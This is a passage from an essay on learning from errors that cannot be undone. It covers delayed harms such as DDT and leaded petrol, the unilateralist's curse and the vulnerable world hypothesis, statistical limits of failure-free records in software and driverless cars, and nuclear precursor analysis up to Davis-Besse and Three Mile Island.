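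This reply narrows Bostrom's conclusion without refuting it. People can use trial and error on the parts of a dangerous system and on smaller versions of the danger, but not on the final failure itself. Whatever keeps a partial failure from becoming final therefore has to work every time.

### Errors that become permanent before anyone sees them

An error can also become permanent before people notice it. Suppose an error becomes permanent *T* years after people make it, persuasive evidence of it takes *F* years to appear, and people need another *R* years to respond. They can correct the error in time only if *F* + *R* is less than *T*. If *T* is 15 years and *F* is 25, even an immediate response comes ten years too late.

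Farmers began using DDT widely in the 1940s and kept spraying it for the roughly twenty-five years it took to learn of the harm. DDT breaks down slowly and builds up in body fat, so predators accumulate more of it than their prey. It thinned the eggshells of birds of prey, and the eggs broke in the nest. By the mid-1960s peregrine falcons had disappeared as a breeding bird from the eastern United States. The American government banned most uses of DDT in 1972, too late to save that population, but the species could still recover because peregrines had survived elsewhere and biologists could breed them in captivity and release their young.

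Early feedback can reassure people about the wrong thing, as it did with leaded petrol. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the following year several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning. Sales stopped for a time, but in 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The deaths were clear evidence that large doses were dangerous, but much weaker evidence about the small doses that everybody near a road would breathe for years. Those small doses harmed children too subtly for a parent or doctor to notice in any one child. Researchers had to compare many children to connect low levels of lead with lower intelligence scores, and much of that research came in the 1970s or later. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

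Lead's damage to a child's developing brain is largely permanent, so people learned of the harm too late to help the children who had already grown up exposed to lead. For society, the error was partly reversible. Blood lead levels fell steeply once countries removed lead from petrol, and later generations of children benefited.

In both cases the product spread so quickly that much of the world had been exposed to it before people understood the harm. Morone and Woodhouse point out that regulators may also have too many possible errors to watch. In the 1980s, American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals commercially, and regulators lacked the information to decide which to examine first.

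### When many independent actors increase the danger

Having many people work independently is valuable when failures stay local, because others can copy the best result and ignore the rest. If one practitioner's failure can harm everybody, the whole community suffers the consequences of the worst result, and each additional practitioner adds to the danger.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg considered a group of people who all want to serve the common good, any one of whom can start a project that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, the group starts such projects more often than it should, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. This happens because the most optimistic member can start a project even when most members correctly judge that it is harmful.

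Suppose that 20 groups are considering a harmful experiment, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. With five groups it would be 23 per cent, and with fifty it would be 92 per cent. To bring the total for 20 groups back down to 5 per cent, each group would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 0.26 per cent. The calculation assumes that the groups make unrelated mistakes. If they all relied on the same flawed study they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one proceeds would be closer to 5 per cent.

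A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity and global risks, gives examples of the problem that include leaking information about weapons, one country deciding by itself to cool the climate, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. The suggested remedies are for members to discuss a project before acting, decide as a group, or defer to the others. Requiring a second group to agree independently before anyone may proceed lowers the chance in the example from 64 to 26 per cent, and requiring a third lowers it to about 8 per cent.

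The same rules would also block good ideas. According to the critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, the original paper concedes that history does not clearly support a principle of conformity. Having more groups also raises the chance that someone pursues a good idea. If an unpopular idea is correct and each of 20 groups has only a 5 per cent chance of pursuing it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Marshall and Warren's explanation of stomach ulcers was one such idea.

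Which effect matters more depends largely on whether others can undo a mistake. If Marshall and Warren had been wrong about ulcers, they would have wasted some years of research. The people who released rabbits in Australia imposed their mistake on the whole continent, and nobody has been able to reverse it. A sensible rule would leave most research alone and require agreement only for projects that could do permanent harm to people outside the group.

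### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Discussion among well-meaning groups would not stop someone who wants to cause harm. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing the colour of the next one. A black ball is a technology that is easy to make, causes extremely widespread harm and has no effective defence. He thinks nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had not required material that is rare and expensive to produce.

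In 2019 Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis. As quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

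The earlier formula shows why those few matter. Suppose that a million people can make such a weapon and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. If they act independently, there is about a 63 per cent chance that somebody uses it within the year, so a government could rightly trust almost everyone and still fail to prevent the disaster.

Nobody knows whether such a technology exists. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who takes the hypothesis seriously but considers it an open question, illustrates how one could remain hidden by imagining a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires cannot burn there, so the inhabitants have no experience of fire. But with a little oxygen and a strong spark, someone could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide,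 and the fire could spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this implausible until they understood the chemistry, and by then they would also know how to start the fire.

Nielsen argues that easy routes to destruction could exist even though billions of years of chance events have not produced one, because those events have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. He adds that someone who understands the science can search where a dangerous arrangement is likely to be. The same prior knowledge that makes engineers' trials less blind could therefore lead them to something that never occurred in nature.

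Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "friendly world hypothesis", which holds that technologies that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely, even if governments remain as weak as they are now. The example of the magnesium planet shows only that a vulnerable world is possible. The lack of a black ball so far does not show which hypothesis is true, because both allow a long run of harmless discoveries.

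If the world is vulnerable, the definition suggests two ways to make it safer. States could become much better at detecting and stopping dangerous projects, or they could create institutions strong enough to enforce global agreements. Critics object that such measures could themselves cause irreversible harm. Bostrom's 2013 paper supports part of this objection. In it, he mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technological change as one way humanity could permanently lose its potential. He also warns that speculation about disasters could provide excuses for aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties, and that badly executed precautions could increase the total risk.

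Sunstein makes a similar point about environmental policy. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries its own risk of irreversible harm. When either choice could cause irreversible losses, irreversibility cannot settle the decision, and people have to compare how likely and how large the losses are. That comparison is especially difficult for global controls, because nobody has tried them on the scale that a vulnerable world might require.

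Global controls would also weaken trial and error in government. Citizens and opposition parties find many of a government's mistakes, and a state that can watch everyone closely enough to prevent any dangerous project can also watch its critics. If every country adopts the same system, people cannot compare it with an alternative. These are reasons to give controls an expiry date and to protect people who criticise them. They do not rule out controls, since a black ball would also destroy the societies the critics want to protect.

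Nielsen wants a response that preserves most of the benefits of a liberal society. He discusses slowing the development of dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, for example by improving how we detect disease outbreaks before making DNA easier to manufacture. Since companies cannot collect payment from everyone they make safer, he suggests that governments might also tax technologies that harm others. A legislature can change such a tax if it works badly, which makes the tax a much safer experiment than a permanent global police force. But a tax would do little to stop someone who already has a cheap means of mass destruction and wants to use it.

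## What a record without failures can prove

People who cannot risk a single failure may still have a long record without one. A reactor's shutdown system may have worked in every test, and humanity has survived for at least 200,000 years. Such a record is evidence of safety, but a rare failure will be missing from most short records even if the risk is unacceptable.

### Counting trials without a failure

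Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. It succeeds once with probability 1 − *p*, so it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails in 1 per cent of uses has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 uses without failing, so 100 successes are only weak evidence that the failure rate is lower. Its chance of getting through 300 is just under 5 per cent, so after 300 successes statisticians would usually reject a failure rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence.

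After *n* uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*, the probability of failure per use, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so *np* is about 3. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a case from the nuclear industry. A power company wanted to show that the software meant to shut down its reactor would fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. The target was modest because the reactor also had a simpler backup that used no software. At 99 per cent confidence the number of failure-free demands needed is

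n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

or 4,603 in whole demands. The company agreed to run 5,000 on a simulator.

The 99 per cent means that software with a true failure probability of one in a thousand or higher would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of passing the test. To say that the software is 99 per cent likely to meet the target, an assessor also needs a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure probability before the test. A prior that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely requires almost the same number of demands, 4,602. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating either result as near-certainty, because the remaining 1 per cent covers every failure probability from one in a thousand up to one. Software that only just met the target would have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in its next thousand demands.

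If the software fails during the test, engineers fix the fault and test again. Requiring another 4,603 demands without a failure ignores both the earlier successes and the failure itself, so a company could eventually pass by repeating the test. Software with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand passes about 1 per cent of such tests, which gives it a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts. Littlewood and Wright propose counting all the demands so far. Under their rule, the repaired software must complete 5,635 more demands without failing if the first failure came on demand 1,000, but only 2,033 more if it came on demand 4,602. Even this rule assumes that the repair has not introduced a new fault.

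### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft software has to meet a much harder target. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers systems that are allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ in a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years to see one failure. Demonstrating this reliability through a record without failures would take longer, since the rule of three requires thirty billion hours in total.

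Large fleets help justify such targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which adds to the risk.

Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take an average of 340,000 years. Testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each later bug tends to take longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some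 large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that engineers can test quickly but that rarely receive inputs in use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. The exception does not apply to flight-control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

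Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone should expect after watching a system run for *x* hours without a failure. Suppose it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that it survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λt). An observer who began by treating all rates as equally plausible will now give each rate a weight of x·e^(−λx), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives

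P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · x·e^(−λx) dλ = x / (x + t)

When *t* equals *x*, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about even odds of running for another 1,000. Its chance of surviving the next ten hours is 99 per cent, and the next 10,000, 9 per cent. Other starting beliefs change these figures, but an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours needs either a billion hours of evidence or strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

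In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical. But running more tests gives people more reason to worry about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the tests would detect a failure. The targets had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

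### Driverless cars

Road deaths are more common than aircraft software failures, but measuring their rate still takes a long time. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was below the human one. The rule of three gives 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

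A decade later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has covered roughly that distance without a human driver. It had driven 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It added 50 million of those miles in the final three months, so it has probably passed 275 million since.

But those miles include at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* recounts that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but the American death rate counts deaths whoever caused them, so a fair comparison must include this one. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and each further death raises it again.

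The calculation also assumes a constant risk. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that developers normally update their cars during road testing and move them to new places, and either change can alter the failure rate. Waymo's record goes back to 2019 and, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, comes from cities where it hardly ever snows. The record is therefore weak evidence about how the current software would drive in a Minnesota winter.

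Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so their rate can be estimated more precisely from the same number of miles. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body funded by insurers, found 81 per cent fewer per mile in a study of 50 million Waymo miles. These results are good reasons to expect fewer deaths too, but that assumes a car that avoids ordinary crashes also avoids the unusual ones that kill people. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

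### Adding evidence that the system has no faults

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may have kept the software simple, inspected every line and proved mathematically that parts of it are correct. These steps would not show whether the software fails once in a million hours or once in a billion, but they may justify some confidence that it has no dangerous faults, in which case it will never fail dangerously.

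Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express this in a formula. Let *f* be the probability that the software is fault-free, and *q* the probability that it fails on each use if it does have faults. Then

P(no failure in n uses) = f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. Someone who is justifiably 90 per cent confident that the software has no faults can be at least 90 per cent confident that it will never fail.

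A failure-free record then adds to that confidence. After *r* uses without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

P(no failure in n more uses) = [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ⁿ] / [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ʳ]

Nobody knows *q*, the probability that faulty software fails on a given use, but *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows that an assessor can use the value that gives the lowest probability of surviving the next *n* uses. If *q* were large, faulty software would probably have failed already, and if it were tiny, the software would probably survive the next *n* uses as well. The worst value is in between, where failures are rare enough not to have happened yet but common enough to happen soon.

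Suppose an assessor thinks the software has a 50 per cent chance of being fault-free, and a fleet of cars then uses it for a year without a failure. Even with the worst value of *q*, the chance of another year without a failure is 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under complete ignorance. If the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence, the chance is 97 per cent. The chance is lower over longer periods, and the assessor who began at 50 per cent can claim only about a 60 per cent chance of ten more years without a failure.

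Rushby and his co-authors think this reasoning explains how the certification of aircraft software works. Regulators want no catastrophic failure in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which may total a hundred million flights or more, but a manufacturer may make only about a thousand test flights. The test flights cannot support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but together with a high *f* they can support one for the first six months, when few of the aircraft are in service. If nothing goes wrong, those six months of flights support a prediction for the next six, with a larger fleet.

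This gradual approach limits how many people an undiscovered fault can harm at first, but it does not ensure that the fault appears while the fleet is small. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had been in service for about seventeen months when the Lion Air aircraft crashed. The approach also works only if the industry can survive a failure. If the first failure would be final for everyone, even the early uses put everyone at risk, and the size of that risk depends on *f*.

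Evidence for *f* is hard to get. Engineers can point to earlier products of the same method, but they know only that nobody has found a fault in those products yet, not that there are none. Even if they knew the products were free of faults, a short run of successes would prove little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, someone with no other information should expect it to work next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, similarly found that excellent records for earlier products raised confidence in a new one only modestly. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

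### When the trials are not independent

Strigini and Povyakalo's method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then use whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic conclusion. Zhao and colleagues applied the approach to driverless cars and found that good evidence gathered before road testing can help substantially, although some targets remain too demanding to verify. They also warned that careless attempts at caution can backfire. If an assessor pessimistically assumes that any faulty system fails on every use, a single success would prove the system fault-free.

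The assumption that trials are independent can cause a larger error. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) used a model in which one result can affect the next. If *x* is the probability of failure on each demand and λ is now the probability that one failure follows another, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

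(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals *x*, the trials are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ equals 1, every result repeats the first, and the chance of *n* successes is 1 − x, however large *n* is. A system that fails on 1 per cent of demands would have almost no chance of passing 4,603 independent tests, but a 99 per cent chance if every test repeated the first result. Real tests can come close to repeating one result if they are all easy in the same way, or if a faulty checking program marks every answer as correct.

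Salako and Zhao considered assessors who gave a 5 per cent probability to positive correlation of this kind. Under the most pessimistic prior consistent with the assessors' beliefs, confidence in the system rose at first and then fell towards zero as tests without failures accumulated.

A simplified example shows why more successes can reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that a system fails on one demand in 10,000 and that the test is sound. The assessor gives the other 5 per cent to the possibility that the system is much worse and the test cannot detect failures. After 1,000 clean results, the assessor should still be about 95 per cent sure that the system is good. But a good system with a sound test would probably have failed at least once in 50,000 demands, while a broken test would report no failures, so after 50,000 clean results that confidence should fall to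 11 per cent.

The effect is weaker if the system might be fault-free, because a fault-free system would also pass every test. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that including this possibility brings the cautious and ordinary calculations much closer together. An assessor can also put known faults into the system to check that the test detects them. If it does, a long record without failures is much more convincing.

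A record that omits details can mislead in a similar way. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied records that counted the errors of a car's safety monitor without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. It found that assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such records even when they tried to be cautious.

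### Humanity's own record

Humanity's survival is also a failure-free record. In the 2019 paper *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used it to estimate the annual risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanic eruptions and diseases. They took the age of our species as 200,000 years. At an annual risk of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, and at one in 87,000 it would be about 10 per cent. They concluded the risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. The genus *Homo* has survived about ten times as long, which suggests an annual risk below one in 870,000.

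This method covers natural dangers that nobody has identified, because it uses only the length of time humans have survived. It assumes that humans could have gone extinct at any time in that period and that the risk was roughly constant. The results are consistent with how long other mammal species tend to last.

One objection is that we could not have observed any other result. *Anthropic Shadow*, a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that people who rely on their own planet's past will underestimate how often the worst disasters happen. Observers exist only on planets where no such disaster has prevented them from existing, so the histories they can examine contain too few disasters.

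If 1,000 planets each have a 50 per cent chance of a huge asteroid impact, about 500 will be hit. If every planet that escapes later has astronomers, but only one in ten of those hit does, there will be 550 planets with astronomers. Only 50 of these, or 9 per cent, will have an impact in their past, although the true chance was 50 per cent. The figure would be 1 per cent if only one in a hundred of the planets hit later had astronomers, and it would be 50 per cent, with no bias, if all of them did.

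The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that our own past could never include a disaster that ended all life, but denies that this biases our estimates the way studying only survivors would.

The disagreement is partly about whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose astronomers on one of these planets start out thinking that the chance of an impact was equally likely to be 50 per cent or 10 per cent, and then find no impact in the planet's past. Of the 1,000 planets, 500 would escape an impact at the higher risk and 900 at the lower. If the astronomers count their survival as evidence, the probability of the lower risk rises to 900/1,400, or 64 per cent. If they take survival for granted, they compare only planets that have astronomers. Of these, 91 per cent would have had no impact at the higher risk and 99 per cent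 at the lower, so the probability of the lower risk rises only to 52 per cent.

The second calculation suits a researcher who picks a planet from a list of survivors. The first seems better for the astronomers themselves, because a high risk would have made their planet less likely to produce them. This supports Thomas's conclusion. But in a large enough universe, some astronomers would exist whether the risk was high or low, and philosophers disagree about what they should infer from their own existence.

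Some evidence, such as the Moon's craters, avoids the problem. The craters record impacts near the Earth that did not threaten anyone living here. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall also tested several ways survivorship could have affected their result, and thought it unlikely to change the bounds much.

Their bound does not cover dangers that people create. For almost all of the 200,000 years, nobody had nuclear weapons or could engineer a disease, so surviving those years is not evidence that people can live safely with either. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without a war that ended humanity, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.7 per cent a year on the risk of such a war. A risk that high would make extinction within a century about 98 per cent likely, so the record excludes only the most extreme estimates. There have also been near misses, which can provide further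 evidence about the risk. For a technology that nobody has used yet, *n* is zero and the rule gives no bound.

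## Learning from near misses and precursors

Events that began like an accident but stopped short of one can give some indication of how close a system has come to disaster, which a long record without a failure does not show. When the accident itself would be irreversible, people can learn from these events instead, as long as they don't mistake a lucky escape for proof that the system works.

### Near misses, precursors and minor failures

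A near miss is an event that could have become the failure of concern but did not, as when the United Airlines crew misunderstood their approach to Washington six weeks before the TWA crash. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known sequence leading to a serious accident. Engineers can identify a precursor only if they have already worked out that sequence, whereas anyone who sees two aircraft pass too close can recognise a near miss.

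A minor failure does little harm and brings no serious accident much closer. Engineers can better distinguish it from a precursor by working out what else would have had to go wrong for a serious accident to happen than by looking at the cost of the damage. A burnt-out pump may be expensive to replace but have no bearing on safety, while a backup generator that fails a routine test hurts nobody but may have left a reactor short of emergency power for months.

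Suppose that a reactor core overheats only if three independent protections fail, and that they fail with probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/50. All three fail together once in 10,000 demands. If the first one fails, the chance that the other two would also have failed is 1 in 1,000. If the first two fail, the chance that the third would also have failed is 1 in 50. The core is undamaged in both cases, but the second event was twenty times more likely to become an accident.

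The same event can be an accident for one party and a near miss for another. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, destroyed a reactor and was a financial disaster for its owner. But Morone and Woodhouse note that the average radiation dose to people living within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of their annual dose from natural sources.

### Learning from samples of one or fewer

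Organisations that rarely have accidents must learn from very few cases. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to do this. One is to study a single event in more detail, by recording more aspects of it, collecting interpretations from people who saw it differently, and judging it by several standards. The Farnborough engineers did something similar when they learned from the wreckage of one Comet and from testing one cabin in a tank.

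An organisation can also learn about accidents it has never had by imagining histories that nearly happened. March, Sproull and Tamuz treat the actual outcome as one draw from a range of outcomes that the same circumstances could have produced. If a plant escaped an accident only because a technician happened to be in the room, its managers should also consider what would have happened if the room had been empty.

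Imagined histories are easy to get wrong because nobody can observe whether they would have happened. March, Sproull and Tamuz distinguish reliable learning, in which members of an organisation come to share an interpretation, from valid learning, in which the interpretation helps them predict and control what happens. A vivid story about a near miss can produce a shared interpretation that doesn't help with prediction or control. They also saw that one event can support opposite lessons. When a pilot avoids a collision, the airline can conclude that collisions are a real danger or that its pilots are good at avoiding them.

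### How the precursor programme works

Reactor engineers can imagine what nearly happened in a more disciplined way, because they know how the parts of a plant depend on each other and roughly how often each part fails. In 1978 a review group recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission analyse precursors in this way. The commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

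The work begins with the reports that plants must send the commission about certain faults and shutdowns. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria and set aside about 85 per cent of them. An analyst reviews the rest and can often dismiss an event with a simple calculation. For the remaining events, the analyst takes a computer model of the particular plant, sets the failures that occurred to certain, and gives most other equipment its usual probability of failing. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event like this one would have damaged the reactor's fuel. In simplified form it is

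P(core damage | event) = Σ (over accident sequences) Π (probabilities of the further failures each sequence needs)

The analyst then considers whether the crew could have restored the lost equipment. A second analyst checks the work, and if the event counts as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

The analysts do not treat equipment that worked on the day as certain to work, because a single success is weak evidence of reliability. The calculation is therefore a form of near-history, which keeps what went wrong and allows for more to have gone wrong.

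Some faults cause no immediate trouble but leave the plant less protected for a while. For these faults, analysts calculate how much the probability of core damage rose over that period, which is roughly the increase in the annual rate multiplied by the time in years. In 2024, for example, a backup generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania turned out to have been unavailable for 96 days. If losing such a generator raised the rate of core damage by 1 in 100,000 a year (an invented figure), the probability would have risen by 10⁻⁵ × 96/365, or about 2.6 in a million.

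The programme generally calls an event a precursor if either measure reaches 1 in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page defines an important precursor as one that reaches 1 in 10,000 and a significant precursor as one that reaches 1 in 1,000.

### A storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts of more than 100 miles an hour damaged all six lines that supplied outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the emergency equipment. Debris clogged a strainer on the cooling water for one generator, so operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours, and the core was not damaged.

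The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) set the probability of losing outside power to 1. It also treated the clogged strainer and the unavailability of a fire pump under maintenance as certain, and assumed that outside power could not return within the first 12 hours. The generators had run well throughout, but the analysis allowed for the chance that both might have failed.

The estimated conditional core damage probability was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250, with a 90 per cent range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The most likely sequence accounted for about 35 per cent of the total. In it, both generators fail, both steam-driven pumps that could supply the reactor with water at high pressure also fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes.

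The estimate depends heavily on the plant's portable pumps and generators, which American plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Without them, the probability would have been about ten times as high, at 7.8 × 10⁻³. But reliable data on this equipment did not yet exist, so the analysts assumed that it failed three times as often as permanently installed equipment. If operators were also five times as likely to make a mistake when using it, the probability would more than double. The estimate is therefore precise enough to distinguish this event from a trivial one, but not to rank it against another event estimated at 1 in 1,000.

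The storm also shows that a precursor need not involve a mistake, so investigators who look only for someone to blame may find little to report. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* describes the event as high-risk compared with other events, although the emergency systems stayed functional and inspectors found no violations.

### What the scores add up to

In 2024 the programme reviewed 165 reports and identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection finding for which the plant had issued no report. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a total of 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74, the Duane Arnold storm and another loss of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The number of precursors can therefore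 fall while the risk rises, if one of them is serious enough. Despite the low total, 16 precursors in the last three years involved failed emergency generators, which equals the highest three-year figure on record.

Adding up the scores gives a rough estimate of how many accidents to expect. From the start of 1974 until the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC lists 24 significant precursors, whose scores total about 0.9. If the scores are right, one core damage accident in those five years was not especially bad luck. Most of the total comes from a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. The 21 significant precursors since the accident, the last in 2002, total about 0.11. The comparison is approximate because the older scores come from cruder models, but the difference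 is large.

The method has a more basic limit, because a computer model can include only the sequences that somebody has thought of. The risk analyst Woody Epstein, in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, complains that such models concentrate on known disturbances and draw attention away from strange combinations. He also reports a finding by Herbert Hecht, a software reliability engineer. All the programs that failed when three rare conditions occurred together had also failed, perhaps less severely, when two occurred. Three-quarters of those that failed under two had also failed under one. Epstein believes the pattern extends to industrial plants, but offers no comparable data for them. If he is right, the first odd failure in a well-tested system deserves more attention than its small consequences suggest.

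### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a false signal interrupted the water supply to a steam generator at Davis-Besse, a new reactor in Ohio. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open. Water and steam escaped from the reactor's cooling system through the valve.

The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. Normally a high level meant the reactor had plenty of water. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about twenty minutes they realised the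 valve was open and closed another valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only about 9 per cent of full power, so the fuel produced little heat and survived.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor, like the one at Davis-Besse, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. A control panel light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut back the emergency water, as the Davis-Besse operators had done. This time the reactor had been running at 97 per cent power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted.

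Several people understood the danger in the eighteen months between the two events, according to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident. Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who had investigated the Davis-Besse event, proposed in November 1977 that the company give its customers clearer instructions about the emergency pumps. In February 1978, his colleague Bert Dunn warned that the same event at higher power could have uncovered the core, and recommended a rule for when operators could safely turn the pumps off.

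The proposal then went to the department that dealt with customers, where staff worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system and damage it. They asked another department to settle the question. By the time of the accident, that department had not answered in writing, and the company had not sent the instruction to the plants. James Creswell, an inspector at the commission, had also been pressing his superiors about events at Davis-Besse. He took his concerns to two of the commissioners six days before the accident.

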